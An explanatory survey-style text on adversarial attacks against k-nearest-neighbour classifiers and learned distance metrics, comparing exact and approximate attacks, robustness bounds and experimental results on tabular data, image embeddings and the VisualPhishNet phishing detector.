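To make a two-class K-NN classifier choose the wrong class, the attacker needs k = (K + 1)/2 of the K closest examples to be from the other class, so at most k − 1 can be from the same class. Each choice of k other-class examples and k − 1 allowed same-class examples gives a separate quadratic program. *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2019) describes the same difficulty geometrically. A K-NN rule divides the input space into regions that share the same K nearest examples, and n stored examples can produce up to "n choose K" regions. With 2,000 examples, that is 2,000 regions for K = 1, up to 1.3 billion for K = 3 and up to 265 trillion for K = 5.

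A better algorithm is unlikely to remove this growth. In *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors*, Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2025) study counterfactual explanations, which are small changes to an input that would have changed the output. Finding the smallest one is the same computation as finding the smallest adversarial perturbation. They prove that for Euclidean K-NN the problem takes polynomial time for any fixed K, but the exponent in their algorithm grows with K, and under standard assumptions in complexity theory no algorithm can avoid such growth. If K is part of the input, the problem is NP-complete. These hardness results also apply to the Mahalanobis distance, since the Euclidean distance is a special case of it.

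The positive result depends on the linear conditions. If the classifier itself uses the L1 distance, the points equally far from two examples no longer form a flat boundary, and Barceló and colleagues show that the problem becomes NP-complete. NP-completeness describes the worst case, and for K = 1 their solvers handled even the NP-hard versions within two minutes on datasets with hundreds of features and thousands of examples.

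### A bound for any K

Wang and colleagues avoid the enumeration with the lower bound from the previous section. If m_ij is the query's triplet margin with same-class example x_i and other-class example x_j, the bound is

smallest successful perturbation ≥ k-th min over j of (k-th max over i of m_ij).

The reason is that the attack needs k other-class examples, each closer to the perturbed input than all but at most k − 1 of the same-class examples. For each of these k examples, the exceptions can exclude at most the k − 1 largest margins, so the perturbation must be at least as long as the k-th largest. Any set of k other-class examples includes one whose required length is the k-th smallest or higher, so the perturbation must be at least as long as the k-th smallest required length.

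In the clinic, K = 3, so k is 2. The second-largest margin is 1.09 for C and 1.65 for D, and the second-smallest of the two is 1.65. The bound is exact here because at a glucose reading just above 7.05, the three closest records are C, B and D, and the majority label is "diabetic".

The bound can be too low. For example, in Euclidean 1-NN, a query at (0, 0) might have same-class examples at (2, 2) and (2, −2) and an other-class example at (4, 0). Each triplet margin is 1.41, so the bound is 1.41. But the shortest move that makes the query as close to the other-class example as to (2, 2) goes diagonally down, while the shortest such move for (2, −2) goes diagonally up. The nearest point that meets both conditions is (2, 0), at distance 2. For K above 1, the bound is looser still because it allows a different set of same-class examples to be ignored for each winner, whereas in a real attack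 all the winners must share one set.

The O(N²) cost comes from computing a margin for every pair of a same-class and an other-class example. For an MNIST digit, that is roughly 6,000 × 54,000 = 324 million margins. Using only some of the same-class examples is faster and still gives a valid bound, but the bound can be lower. The bound also holds with more than two classes, because an attacker still needs k other-class examples among the K closest. Even that may not be enough for the attack to succeed, since those examples' votes can be split between classes.

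In 2019, Wang and colleagues measured how the gap between bound and attack grows, using Euclidean K-NN to tell handwritten zeros from eights. The figures are mean L2 lengths over 100 correctly classified test digits. The greedy attack solves a few selected quadratic programs, and the straight-line attack moves the query towards a nearby group of examples from the other class.

| K | Lower bound | Greedy attack | Straight-line attack |
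|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.27 | 2.49 | 2.89 |
| 3 | 2.23 | 3.09 | 3.72 |
| 5 | 2.20 | 3.42 | 3.90 |
| 9 | 2.18 | 3.79 | 4.17 |

As K grows, the lower bound falls slightly, but the greedy attack needs perturbations that are 50% longer. A larger K might make the classifier more robust, or it might only make the attack less effective. These figures don't show which, because the true minimum perturbation size could lie anywhere between the two columns.

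### Approximate attacks on nearest-neighbour rules

One shortcut is to move the query straight towards an example of another class until the output changes. This always works eventually for 1-NN, but the path can be much longer than necessary. Suppose the query is at (0, 0), a same-class example is at (−1, 10) and an other-class example is at (2, 10). Moving the query 0.5 to the right changes the output, whereas moving it straight towards (2, 10) takes a distance of 2.55. Changing the angle between these two directions can make the ratio of the distances arbitrarily large.

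Since the exact answer is available for 1-NN, it provides a check on the approximations. In their 2019 experiments on MNIST, Wang and colleagues obtained these means over 100 correctly classified digits:

| Method | Mean L2 perturbation |
|---|---|
| Lower bound | 1.37 |
| Exact | 1.49 |
| Quadratic program for the nearest other-class example only | 1.53 |
| Gradient attack on a smoothed version of 1-NN | 1.62 |
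| Straight line, best of ten targets | 1.76 |
| Straight line, one target | 1.85 |
| Towards the mean of another class | 4.56 |

The last row alone would make the classifier seem three times as robust as it is. Solving the programs for the ten nearest other-class examples already matched the exact mean to three decimal places, so the attacker seldom has to check more distant examples.

An attack can also use only the model's output label. Wang and colleagues use one such method, the Boundary Attack, on their 11-NN classifiers. It starts from an input that the model already gets wrong and makes small random moves towards the original, keeping a move only if the output is still wrong. It needs no gradient, and the same program works for any distance. But it does not use the stored examples, and a search that stalls early returns a perturbation longer than necessary. This may explain part of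 the wide gap in the first section between the empirical and certified errors of Euclidean K-NN.

A white-box attacker can instead replace the vote with a smooth function that behaves similarly. Sitawarin and Wagner (2020), in *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models*, minimise

Σᵢ max(0, wᵢ(‖x̃ᵢ − (x + δ)‖² − τ²) + Δ) + c‖δ‖².

The x̃ᵢ are a few stored examples chosen to guide the search, half from the true class and half from another class. The threshold τ is the distance to the K-th nearest neighbour, wᵢ is 1 for other-class examples and −1 for same-class ones, and Δ is a tiny constant that prevents ties. The sum reaches zero once all the chosen other-class examples lie inside the threshold and all the same-class ones lie outside it. The last term keeps the perturbation small.

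The threshold and the chosen examples are suitable only near the point where they were set. As the query moves, its K-th neighbour changes, and same-class examples that were irrelevant at the start become close enough to matter. An earlier version of the attack kept both the threshold and the examples fixed, while this one updates them every few steps. It also runs from several starting points, including the nearest other-class examples, so that some searches begin across the decision boundary.

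Sitawarin and Wagner tested the gradient attack on threes and fives from MNIST, with 2,000 stored digits. For K = 1, its mean perturbation was 2.75, compared with an exact value of 2.48. For K = 5, it was 3.09, compared with 3.25 for the approximate region search of Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, which solves programs only for the regions around the nearest examples from other classes. The gradient attack took 5 minutes and the region search 44 hours. For K = 1, the exact region search took 30 hours. The 2019 algorithm that skips programs took three minutes for 100 digits with a reference set 30 times as large, but it ran on different hardware.

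*Adversarial Examples for k-Nearest Neighbor Classifiers Based on Higher-Order Voronoi Diagrams* (2020) uses geometry to attack classifiers with K above 1. Its algorithm searches outwards from the query's region through neighbouring regions until it reaches one with a different label. With unlimited time, the result is exact. For large K, the algorithm uses approximations, which found smaller perturbations than earlier attacks did on a variety of datasets.

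### Gradient attacks on deep embeddings

Quadratic programs do not carry over to a neural embedding. The conditions are still linear in the embedding f(x), but a linear condition on f(x) is not a linear condition on the pixels. The distances do have gradients, however. With J the Jacobian of the network at x,

∇ₓ d(x, x′) = Jᵀ(f(x) − f(x′)) / d(x, x′).

The difference f(x) − f(x′) is the direction in embedding space that leads away from x′, and Jᵀ translates it into a change to the pixels. A PGD attack can push the input away from a same-class example,

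x_{t+1} = Π(x_t + s ∇ₓ d(x_t, x⁺)),

or pull it towards an other-class one,

x_{t+1} = Π(x_t − s ∇ₓ d(x_t, x⁻)),

where s is the step size and Π moves the result back inside the permitted radius. Panum and colleagues run five steps, each two-fifths of the radius long. The steps add up to the full width of the permitted region, so the attack can reach any point in it from a random start. As the comparison example they choose the query's nearest same-class neighbour, which they regard as the ideal setting for the attacker. A distant same-class example would be a poor choice, since pushing the query away from it can leave the nearest neighbour, and hence the output, unchanged.

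Pushing and pulling can give very different results. The triplet from the previous section, with x = (0, 0), x⁺ = (1, 0), x⁻ = (2, 0.2) and M = diag(1, 100), has an adversarial margin of 0.17. Pushing the query away from x⁺ moves it straight to the left. This increases its distance to x⁺, but x⁻ remains farther away however far the query moves, so the attack fails at every radius. Pulling succeeds with a single step of length 0.175 towards x⁻ under the learned distance, only slightly more than the exact margin. An evaluator who tried only pushing would therefore wrongly conclude that this metric is perfectly robust, when it is one of the most fragile in the table.

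Starting the push from a random point near the query makes it work some of the time. If the start is slightly above the query in the second feature, the factor of 100 in M amplifies the offset and the attack moves up across the boundary, but if it is slightly below, the attack moves down and fails. Several random starts would almost certainly include one that works. An attacker who pulls should also try more than one other-class example, because the nearest is not always the easiest to reach.

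### Displacing an input from its own embedding

The attacker can also compute a perturbation without comparison examples or labels, by looking for the point z within the radius that maximises d(z, x), the distance between the embeddings of the perturbed input and the original. Panum and colleagues include this version of the attack in one of their training objectives.

This attack cannot start at the original input. The gradient of the squared displacement with respect to z is

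2Jᵀ(f(z) − f(x)),

with J taken at z. At z = x the difference is zero, and so is the gradient. The displacement is at its minimum there, and every direction looks equally flat. Using the unsquared distance does not help, since its gradient formula then divides zero by zero. FGSM from the original input would return the input unchanged, and the evaluator would record a success rate of zero for any network whatever.

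Starting from a small random offset δ avoids the zero gradient at x. Near x, the squared displacement is about δᵀJᵀJδ, where J is the network's Jacobian at x, and its gradient is 2JᵀJδ. Each step therefore multiplies the components of δ that the network stretches more by larger factors. With JᵀJ = diag(1, 100) and an offset of (0.01, 0.01), the first gradient is (0.02, 2), which points almost entirely along the second feature. Repeated steps turn δ towards the direction that the network stretches most.

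A large displacement does not guarantee a wrong output, because the embedding may move away from examples of every class. In the two-feature example, half of the random starts move the input away from x⁻. The attack therefore measures how far an embedding can move, which is useful when labels are missing. Finding the error rate still requires a nearest-neighbour search on the perturbed input.

### When a weak attack passes for a robust model

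Sitawarin and Wagner show how much a published robustness figure can owe to the attack behind it. They ran both versions of their attack on several MNIST models that combine K-NN with neural networks, and on plain K-NN. Mean L2 perturbations for three of them were:

| Model | Earlier attack | Improved attack |
|---|---|---|
| Plain K-NN, K = 5 | 3.32 | 2.19 |
| K-NN on embeddings from an ordinary network | 2.10 | 1.52 |
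| K-NN on embeddings from an adversarially trained network | 2.93 | 2.30 |

A standard classifier with adversarial training (training on attacked inputs) had a mean perturbation size of 2.83 under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest perturbation that succeeds. Two of the three K-NN models beat this classifier under the earlier attack, but none does under the improved one. The new ranking is also provisional, because the 2.83 comes from an attack too and may be too high.

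In the earlier results, the attack failed on 3% to 6% of the test digits for these three models, even though it had no limit on the size of the perturbation. Without a limit, an attacker can turn any digit into any other and so can always produce a wrong output. These failures therefore mean that the search got stuck.

Checking whether a perturbation has worked against a deep metric model requires searching the whole reference set. Panum and colleagues therefore switched off early stopping in their Carlini–Wagner attack, and they warn that its settings may not be optimal. For one model adversarially trained on bird photographs, Recall@1 was 40.6% under this attack but 26.4% under PGD with the same L2 radius of 4.

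## Accuracy lost on small tabular datasets

Tables with a few thousand records are small enough for the exact 1-NN attack, so researchers can measure the most damage an attacker could cause. Wang and colleagues measured it for plain Euclidean distance and for the four linear metric learners from the first section. On two of their three tables, 1-NN made more errors under attack with every learned distance than with Euclidean distance. On the third, it made fewer errors with three of the four learned distances than with Euclidean distance.

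### The attack experiment

The three tables are:

- Splice holds stretches of DNA, each 60 letters long. The task is to recognise splice junctions, the points where a cell cuts out unused material when it reads a gene. It has 60 features, two classes and 1,000 training records.
- Pendigits holds digits written with a pen on a tablet, each stored as the coordinates of eight points along the stroke. It has 16 features, ten classes and 7,494 training records.
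- Satimage holds satellite measurements of small patches of land, and the task is to name the ground cover at the centre. It has 36 features, six classes and 4,435 training records.

Wang and colleagues trained each metric on all the training records, using the default settings of a Python library. They drew 1,000 test records at random and computed the smallest L2 perturbation that makes 1-NN misclassify each one. The table gives the exact error rates, in percent, on clean records and at one perturbation radius per dataset.

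| Distance | Splice, clean | Splice, 0.2 | Pendigits, clean | Pendigits, 0.2 | Satimage, clean | Satimage, 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 32.0 | 67.7 | 3.2 | 34.7 | 10.8 | 64.2 |
| NCA | 13.0 | 40.4 | 3.4 | 58.6 | 10.3 | 71.0 |
| LMNN | 19.0 | 53.3 | 2.9 | 57.0 | 9.2 | 66.5 |
| ITML | 30.6 | 67.9 | 4.9 | 79.4 | 12.7 | 80.7 |
| LFDA | 26.4 | 60.5 | 4.2 | 60.3 | 12.5 | 83.6 |

Pendigits shows the problem most clearly. LMNN has the lowest clean error, 2.9% compared with 3.2% for Euclidean distance, but at radius 0.2 its error is 57.0% compared with 34.7%. The clean difference of three digits in a thousand is not meaningful. Euclidean distance has an error of 2.3% on the full test set of 3,498 digits, so the choice of sample changes the error more than the choice between these two metrics. The difference under attack is far too large to be explained by sampling, since each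 error rate under attack has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points.

The 22-point gap corresponds to a moderate difference in the size of the attack. By interpolation between the tested radii, half the Pendigits records fail at a radius of about 0.26 under Euclidean distance, 0.18 under LMNN or NCA, and 0.14 under ITML. An attacker therefore needs a change about 30% smaller against LMNN than against Euclidean distance. Euclidean distance is not robust either, since it gets 96.9% of the records wrong at radius 0.5.

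On Satimage, LMNN and Euclidean distance are too close to separate with 1,000 records, while NCA, ITML and LFDA are clearly worse. The tested radii are also too large for this dataset. Even the smallest, 0.15, causes errors on most records with Euclidean distance, and at 0.3 the errors are 86.4% for Euclidean distance and 87.1% for LMNN. Any larger difference between the two at smaller radii would not show up in these results.

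Wang and colleagues found much larger gaps when they ran the same linear methods on images stored as raw pixels. On MNIST, which has 784 pixels per image, LMNN and Euclidean distance have similar clean errors of 3.2% and 3.3%, but at radius 0.5 their errors are 64.1% and 11.2%. More features probably give a metric learner more directions in which the clean data hardly vary, and heavy weights on such directions help an attacker, as described in the second section.

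### Why Splice is different

On Splice, NCA has lower error than Euclidean distance both on clean records (13.0% vs. 32.0%) and at radius 0.2 (40.4% vs. 67.7%). Wang and colleagues attribute the result at radius 0.2 to the poor clean accuracy of Euclidean distance, since records it misclassifies before the attack still count as errors.

NCA's higher initial accuracy on Splice only partly explains its higher accuracy under attack. NCA also makes individual Splice records harder to attack. Of the records that each metric classifies correctly at first, the attack flips just under a third under NCA and just over half under Euclidean distance. Pendigits shows the reverse, with 57% flipped under NCA and about a third under Euclidean distance.

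The margin formula suggests why. Euclidean distance gives all 60 letters equal weight, although the letters near the junction are the most informative. Differences at the uninformative positions make x⁺ − x⁻ longer, which increases the denominator, but they add nothing systematic to the numerator, because same-class and other-class examples differ from the query there by similar amounts. A metric that gives these positions little weight reduces the denominator and keeps most of the useful part of the numerator. Learning a distance can thus improve robustness when Euclidean distance is a poor measure of similarity. On Pendigits, Euclidean distance was already good, so training could improve accuracy only a little.

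### Results with eleven neighbours

For K = 11, Wang and colleagues had to bracket the true error between an empirical error, found with the label-only Boundary Attack, and a certified error, computed from their lower bound. Each entry below gives the range from the empirical to the certified error, in percent.

| Distance | Splice, 0.2 | Pendigits, 0.2 | Satimage, 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 52.6–82.6 | 15.5–31.6 | 23.7–57.9 |
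| NCA | 27.4–41.5 | 24.6–60.7 | 29.7–67.0 |
| LMNN | 35.7–63.0 | 24.6–56.8 | 26.9–61.3 |
| ITML | 52.5–84.3 | 34.3–77.3 | 41.1–76.8 |
| LFDA | 46.6–70.5 | 24.8–59.5 | 38.9–77.9 |

On Pendigits and Satimage, both ends of the error range are higher for every learned distance than for Euclidean distance. This agrees with the 1-NN results but is weaker evidence, because most of the ranges overlap. For example, the true errors on Pendigits could be 30% for Euclidean distance and 25% for LMNN. The figures don't prove that LMNN or NCA is less robust than Euclidean distance for K = 11 at any tested radius on either dataset.

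Two comparisons hold whatever the true errors are. On Pendigits, the attack on ITML succeeds on 34.3% of records, while Euclidean distance loses at most 31.6%. On Splice, NCA loses at most 41.5%, while Euclidean distance loses at least 52.6%.

The ranges also show that voting among 11 neighbours reduces the error on Satimage. Euclidean 1-NN has an exact error of 64.2% there, while the 11-NN error is between 23.7% and 57.9%, so the size of the reduction is uncertain.

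### Random noise on 13 tables

Yang and colleagues tested LMNN and other methods with random noise on 13 tables from the public UCI repository. They standardised every column, scaled every record to length one and classified with 3-NN. For all but the largest table, they averaged the results over 20 random splits, with 30% of the records held out for testing. They tuned LMNN on each table, whereas Wang and colleagues used default settings.

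The noise had a signal-to-noise ratio of 5 decibels. By the usual definition, this makes it about 0.56 long for a record of length one. Yang and colleagues also ran an actual attack, which moves each test record by only 0.2. The attack takes its direction from the triplet formula, using the record's nearest same-class and other-class examples under the learned distance. Here are the accuracies in percent for seven of the tables:

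| Table | Records | Features | Euclidean: clean | Noise | Attack | LMNN: clean | Noise | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segment | 2,310 | 19 | 94.8 | 88.2 | 76.1 | 95.3 | 81.0 | 56.8 |
| WDBC | 569 | 30 | 96.3 | 95.9 | 93.6 | 97.0 | 91.7 | 59.3 |
| Sonar | 208 | 60 | 85.2 | 83.5 | 71.8 | 86.7 | 83.6 | 42.4 |
| Wine | 178 | 13 | 95.3 | 94.2 | 90.3 | 97.3 | 93.3 | 84.1 |
| Iris | 150 | 4 | 87.1 | 79.8 | 78.7 | 87.1 | 78.6 | 76.3 |
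| Breast cancer | 683 | 9 | 97.2 | 96.8 | 96.3 | 97.1 | 96.3 | 95.4 |
| Australian | 690 | 14 | 82.8 | 82.3 | 79.1 | 83.7 | 82.5 | 80.0 |

Noise affects LMNN most on Segment, a table of measurements from small image regions, where its accuracy falls from 95.3% to 81.0%. Accuracy with Euclidean distance falls from 94.8% to 88.2%. On WDBC, which describes cell nuclei from breast tumours, LMNN's accuracy drops from 97.0% to 91.7%, while accuracy with Euclidean distance barely changes. The effect is slight on Breast cancer (a different table from WDBC), Australian (credit applications), and a larger credit table with 30,000 records. LMNN is more accurate than Euclidean distance on eight of the 13 tables with clean records, but on only three with noise.

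The adversarial perturbation is only about a third as long as the noise, but it lowers accuracy far more on some datasets. The difference is most striking on Sonar, where LMNN and Euclidean distance have almost identical accuracies with noise, 83.6% and 83.5%. Under attack, LMNN falls to 42.4%, below the 50% expected from random guessing between two classes, while Euclidean distance keeps 71.8%. LMNN does better than Euclidean distance under attack on only one of the 13 datasets, Australian.

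An attacker may be able to lower accuracy further than these figures show. The attack targets a single triplet, and bringing one example from another class closer may not change the majority among three neighbours. An exact attack could choose better targets, so the accuracies under attack are best read as upper limits.

Yang and colleagues observe that LMNN loses the most accuracy on tables with many features relative to the number of records, such as Sonar and WDBC, probably because the metric stretches a few directions to separate the classes. Other learned distances give different results. SCML, which builds M from simple components, falls to 28.2% on Sonar but keeps 87.5% on WDBC. A prototype classifier with a learned distance keeps 60.4% on Sonar and 90.9% on WDBC. Neither matches Euclidean distance on either table.

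ITML's poor results in the first experiment were surprising, since its objective keeps M close to the matrix for Euclidean distance. Yang and colleagues added the same kind of penalty to LMNN and tuned its strength on each table. That version kept 91.1% accuracy on WDBC under attack, while ordinary LMNN kept 59.3%. ITML may therefore have done badly because of its default settings.

### How much the small test sets can show

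Sonar has about 62 test records in each split and Iris has 45, so misclassifying one more Iris flower lowers accuracy by 2.2 percentage points. For the noise test, Yang and colleagues repeatedly added fresh noise to the same records to make 10,000 noisy copies. This averages out the randomness of the noise but adds no new flowers or sonar echoes. The 20 splits help more, though they reuse the same few hundred records.

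Robustness also varied much more between splits than accuracy did. LMNN's clean accuracy on WDBC had a standard deviation of 1.3 points, compared with 12.7 points for its accuracy under attack. Some of the trained metrics must have been far more fragile than others, even though their clean accuracy differed little. Wang and colleagues report a single set of results for each learned distance, so their figures could shift noticeably with a different training sample. Their 1,000 test records give a precise measurement of one trained metric but little information about how a metric trained on another sample would perform.

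The choice of tables is another limitation. A reviewer for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS called the four smaller datasets in the paper by Wang and colleagues, which include these three tables, very simple and easy to classify, and doubted that they showed the method's practical value. The researchers replied that such datasets are common in metric-learning papers. That is a fair defence of using them to compare methods, but it does not show that the same losses would occur in a hospital or a bank.

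### What a radius means in real units

A radius of 0.2 is meaningful only if we know the scale of the columns, and Wang and colleagues do not state how they scaled theirs. They cite the dataset collection of LIBSVM, a machine-learning software library, whose maintainers linearly scale most sets to the range −1 to 1 or 0 to 1. The original Pendigits coordinates are whole numbers from 0 to 100, according to the description on OpenML, a public dataset repository. A shift of 0.2 on that scale could hardly flip a third of the outputs, so the experiment must have used a scaled version.

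If the columns run from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.2 lets an attacker move one coordinate by 20 units out of 100, or all 16 by 5 units each. The second shifts every pen point by about 7% of the width of the writing area, which would make the digit look a little shaky. If the columns run from −1 to 1, these shifts are half as large.

The Satimage columns are brightness values between 0 and 255, according to RDocumentation's page for the *Satellite* dataset. If these values are scaled to between 0 and 1, a radius of 0.15 allows a change of at most 38 levels in one value, or about 6 levels in each of the 36 values at once. The radii for Pendigits and Satimage therefore correspond to different physical changes, so the two datasets' error rates at similar radii are not comparable.

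Another reviewer asked whether the radius should depend on the typical length of the training records. The researchers replied that the radii are only for displaying the results, and that they could plot the error as a curve over all radii. A full curve removes the arbitrary choice of radius when comparing two distances on the same table, but it doesn't show which radii a real attacker could reach.

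Scaling also affects the Euclidean baseline. Euclidean distance on scaled columns is a Mahalanobis distance on the original columns, with M set by the scaling instead of by training, as when heart rate is divided by ten in the clinic example. Sensible scaling may explain part of the baseline's good performance.

The units are easier to recover in the experiments by Yang and colleagues. A standardised WDBC record has 30 features and a typical length of √30, or about 5.5 standard deviations, which the researchers then scale to one. A perturbation of 0.2 therefore equals about 1.1 standard deviations if it is all in one measurement, or 0.2 standard deviations in each of the 30. Measurement error could plausibly produce changes of that size, though seldom in the worst direction.

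Scaling every record to length one keeps the proportions between features but discards the record's overall size. Fourclass, another of the 13 tables, has only two features, so scaling reduces each record to an angle. Euclidean 3-NN reaches 75.1% accuracy on the clean scaled records and 69.1% with noise, but these figures are a poor guide to how a metric would perform on the original table. The problem is smaller with 30 or 60 features.

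### Standard classifiers on similar tables

The largest recent comparison of attacks on tabular data, *TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025), covers standard classifiers. It tested five white-box attacks on logistic regression, a small neural network and two transformer models (neural networks that weigh features against one another) across 11 tabular datasets. It scaled numerical columns from 0 to 1 and included Gaussian noise as a baseline.

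Attacks that limit the largest change to any column, such as FGSM and PGD, succeeded most consistently. Their success rate most often stopped rising at a budget of 0.3, or 30% of each column's range. In the clinic's table, where glucose runs from 5.0 to 9.0, this budget would allow a change of 1.2, which is large for a real patient, as described in the first section. A high success rate at this budget is therefore poor evidence of a practical threat, and success rates at smaller budgets matter more.

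On the eight purely numerical tables, logistic regression was the easiest model to attack, and its attack success rate often jumped suddenly at some budget. Attacks on the neural networks usually needed larger changes. On WDBC, one of the 11 tables, the four models had clean accuracies between 90.4% and 97.4%. Nearest-neighbour classifiers also fall in this range on WDBC, but the results under attack are not comparable, because He and colleagues used different scaling and mostly a different norm from Yang and colleagues. The benchmark also contains no nearest-neighbour or metric model. Its two wine-quality tables are unrelated to the Wine table above.

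Some of the benchmark's figures should be read with caution. On WDBC, attacks on one transformer sometimes succeeded less often with a larger budget. An ideal attack never does worse with a larger budget, so these attacks must have missed perturbations that exist. On Phoneme, which has five columns, the reported average L2 length of PGD perturbations against logistic regression is 1.27. The stated budget of 0.3 per column allows at most 0.67, so it cannot have applied there.

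### Columns an attacker cannot move freely

All the attacks on metric models in this section treat a record as a point that can move in any direction. Many columns in real tables do not allow this, and Splice is an extreme case. If the file codes the four DNA letters as equally spaced numbers, two different letters are at least 0.33 apart on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.67 apart on a scale from −1 to 1. An attacker limited to real sequences could then not change a single letter at a radius of 0.2, and the perturbed records behind the 40.4% and 67.7% errors would not be DNA sequences.

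A discrepancy in the K = 11 results supports this reading of the file. With two classes, the certified error at radius zero should equal the clean error unless some distances are tied. On Splice, the two are equal for all the learned distances, but for Euclidean distance the certified error is 33.3% and the clean error is 30.6%. Columns with only a few possible values produce many exact ties under Euclidean distance, and unequal learned weights break them.

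Categories without an order cause a similar problem. Software usually replaces such a column with one yes/no column per category, and exactly one of these may hold a 1 in each row. In Adult, a table of census records used by He and colleagues, eight categorical columns become 99 yes/no columns. Most of the attacks on neural networks changed the numerical columns and left the yes/no columns almost untouched, but PGD altered about half of them.

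He and colleagues suggest that PGD's projection step helps it navigate the categories, but PGD's outputs cannot be valid records. Switching a person from one category to another changes two yes/no columns, so a valid attack could alter at most 16 of the 99. PGD's random start is a simpler explanation. It pushes every column up or down at random, and if the software then clips values to between 0 and 1, about half the columns return to where they began.

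Numerical columns can also constrain one another. The eight pen points of a Pendigits record lie at equal distances along the stroke, so moving one alone breaks the spacing. Satimage records describe overlapping patches of a satellite image, and each pixel belongs to as many as nine patches, so altering the ground or the image would change several records together. He et al. review attacks on standard classifiers that account for such links or give each change a financial cost. One of them, CAPGD, is a version of PGD that keeps perturbed records consistent with the table's rules.

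Their benchmark checks whether perturbed records look unusual, but it does not impose these rules. The check is itself a Mahalanobis distance, with the inverse of the data's covariance matrix as M, and it is not trained on class labels. It gives a large distance to any change that breaks the normal relations between columns. On Adult, it flags nearly all records from FGSM and PGD as outliers, but only 20% to 46% of those from DeepFool, an attack that searches for a small change that crosses the decision boundary.

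Such a check would catch the attack on LMNN in the second section's simulation, where the third feature was almost exactly the sum of the other two. The average successful change is tiny, but it moves a record about eight standard deviations off the plane on which the data lie. If the third feature had to equal the sum, the attacker could not move records off the plane, and LMNN's margin would be much larger.

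WDBC probably has the same weakness on a larger scale. Its columns include the radius, perimeter and area of cell nuclei, which are nearly functions of one another. LMNN's fall to 59.3% accuracy may well depend on changes that break the relationships between these columns. Someone who tampered with the microscope image would struggle to produce such changes, because a nucleus with a larger radius also has a longer perimeter. Editing the numbers in the patient's record would be an easy way to produce them, unless the software checked the numbers for consistency.

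## Accuracy lost by deep image embeddings

Deep image embeddings lose far more accuracy under attack than distance metrics learned from small tabular datasets. In an early systematic measurement, Panum and colleagues found that inconspicuous changes to photographs can lower Recall@1 from about 70% to below 1%.

### Birds, cars, products and web pages

Panum and colleagues trained ResNet50, a standard image-recognition network, to produce embeddings. They trained one set of models with the contrastive loss and another with the triplet loss, on four collections:

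- CUB200 has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species.
- CARS196 has 16,185 photographs of 196 car models.
- SOP has 120,053 photographs of 22,634 products from eBay listings.
- VisualPhish has 10,558 screenshots of web pages from 146 brands, including phishing pages that imitate them.

The test classes for birds, cars and products were absent from training. The attack was the five-step PGD from the third section, which pushes each query away from its nearest same-class neighbour. The table gives Recall@1 in percent, averaged over five random seeds.

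| Collection | Triplet: clean | L∞ 0.01 | L2 4 | Contrastive: clean | L∞ 0.01 | L2 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB200 | 59.3 | 4.0 | 9.6 | 59.1 | 3.9 | 8.6 |
| CARS196 | 74.0 | 0.7 | 2.9 | 74.0 | 1.4 | 3.7 |
| SOP | 69.6 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 71.8 | 0.7 | 2.3 |
| VisualPhish | 81.9 | 20.8 | 34.6 | 78.2 | 35.7 | 45.5 |

If colour values run from 0 to 1, an L∞ radius of 0.01 lets each value change by up to about 2.5 brightness levels out of 255. Under this attack, the triplet model retrieves an image of the right car model 0.7% of the time. This is no better than picking a reference image at random, which would be right about 1% of the time because the test set has 98 car models.

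The L2 results overstate accuracy under attack. By the first section's calculation, the L2 radius of 4 permits every perturbation that the L∞ radius permits, and many others, so an ideal L2 attack would reduce accuracy at least as much as an L∞ attack. The measured L2 loss was smaller in all eight comparisons, so the L2 attack must have missed more damaging perturbations, perhaps because five steps were too few. The L∞ attack was equally short, so the accuracies measured under it may also be too high, though accuracy could fall much further only on the phishing pages.

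### Why phishing pages held up better

Panum and colleagues suspect that the phishing data's distribution explains its higher Recall@1 under attack, but they did not test this. The way the data was collected and split suggests more specific reasons.

Abdelnabi, Krombholz and Fritz (2019), who built the collection, explain in *VisualPhishNet* that its training data include 40% of the phishing pages and the genuine pages of the brands that the test pages imitate. Panum and colleagues kept this split, so they tested their phishing models on brands from the training data, whereas they tested their bird models on species that were not in the training data.

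Phishing pages are also deliberate copies. Abdelnabi and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of their detector's correct matches were exact or very close copies of a stored page. A query that starts very close to a same-class example usually has a large distance margin, so the attacker has to change the distances more to cause an error.

Finally, a few brands account for most of the phishing pages. An embedding pushed to a more or less arbitrary place will still land near the right brand fairly often if that brand is common. Some of the remaining 20.8% may therefore be luck. Nobody has run an experiment that separates these explanations, so the phishing result is weak evidence that screenshots are inherently harder to attack than photographs.

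### The dispute over VisualPhishNet

VisualPhishNet is a phishing detector that uses an embedding trained on triplets. It stores embeddings of pages from trusted websites. When a user visits a page on any other domain, it finds the nearest stored page and raises an alarm if the distance is below a threshold.

Abdelnabi and colleagues attacked their own detector with FGSM, using the triplet loss. Before the attack, the detector matched 81% of phishing pages to the right brand. A perturbation of 0.01, which they considered already noticeable on a screenshot, reduced this share by a relative 22.8%, to about 63%. Fine-tuning the network partly on attacked pages cut the relative drop to 9.8%, and they concluded that the retrained detector was robust to slight adversarial noise.

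When Panum and colleagues attacked VisualPhishNet with PGD at the same radius, its Recall@1 fell from 64.0% to 42.8%, a loss of one third. They attribute the difference from the earlier result to the attack method or to their attack being stronger.

The earlier attack was probably weak. It compared each phishing page with a sampled page from another website, and an attack on the triplet loss does nothing if that page is already far enough away, as the third section explained. Abdelnabi and colleagues report that random triplets often have zero or small loss, which is why they searched for harder ones during training. Their iterative attack's result also suggests a weak attack, because five steps of 0.002 did slightly less damage than a single step of 0.01, although several small steps normally do more.

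The two tests are not directly comparable, however. Their clean results differ by 17 points, even though the detector is supposed to be the same. One possible cause is that Abdelnabi and colleagues searched the training screenshots, whereas Panum and colleagues define Recall@1 by the nearest neighbour within the test set. Panum and colleagues also do not say whether they attacked the retrained version.

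VisualPhishNet was still more robust than the ordinary models that Panum and colleagues trained on the same screenshots. It kept 67% of its clean Recall@1, compared with 46% for the contrastive model and 25% for the triplet model. But it was probably less robust than its developers had reported.

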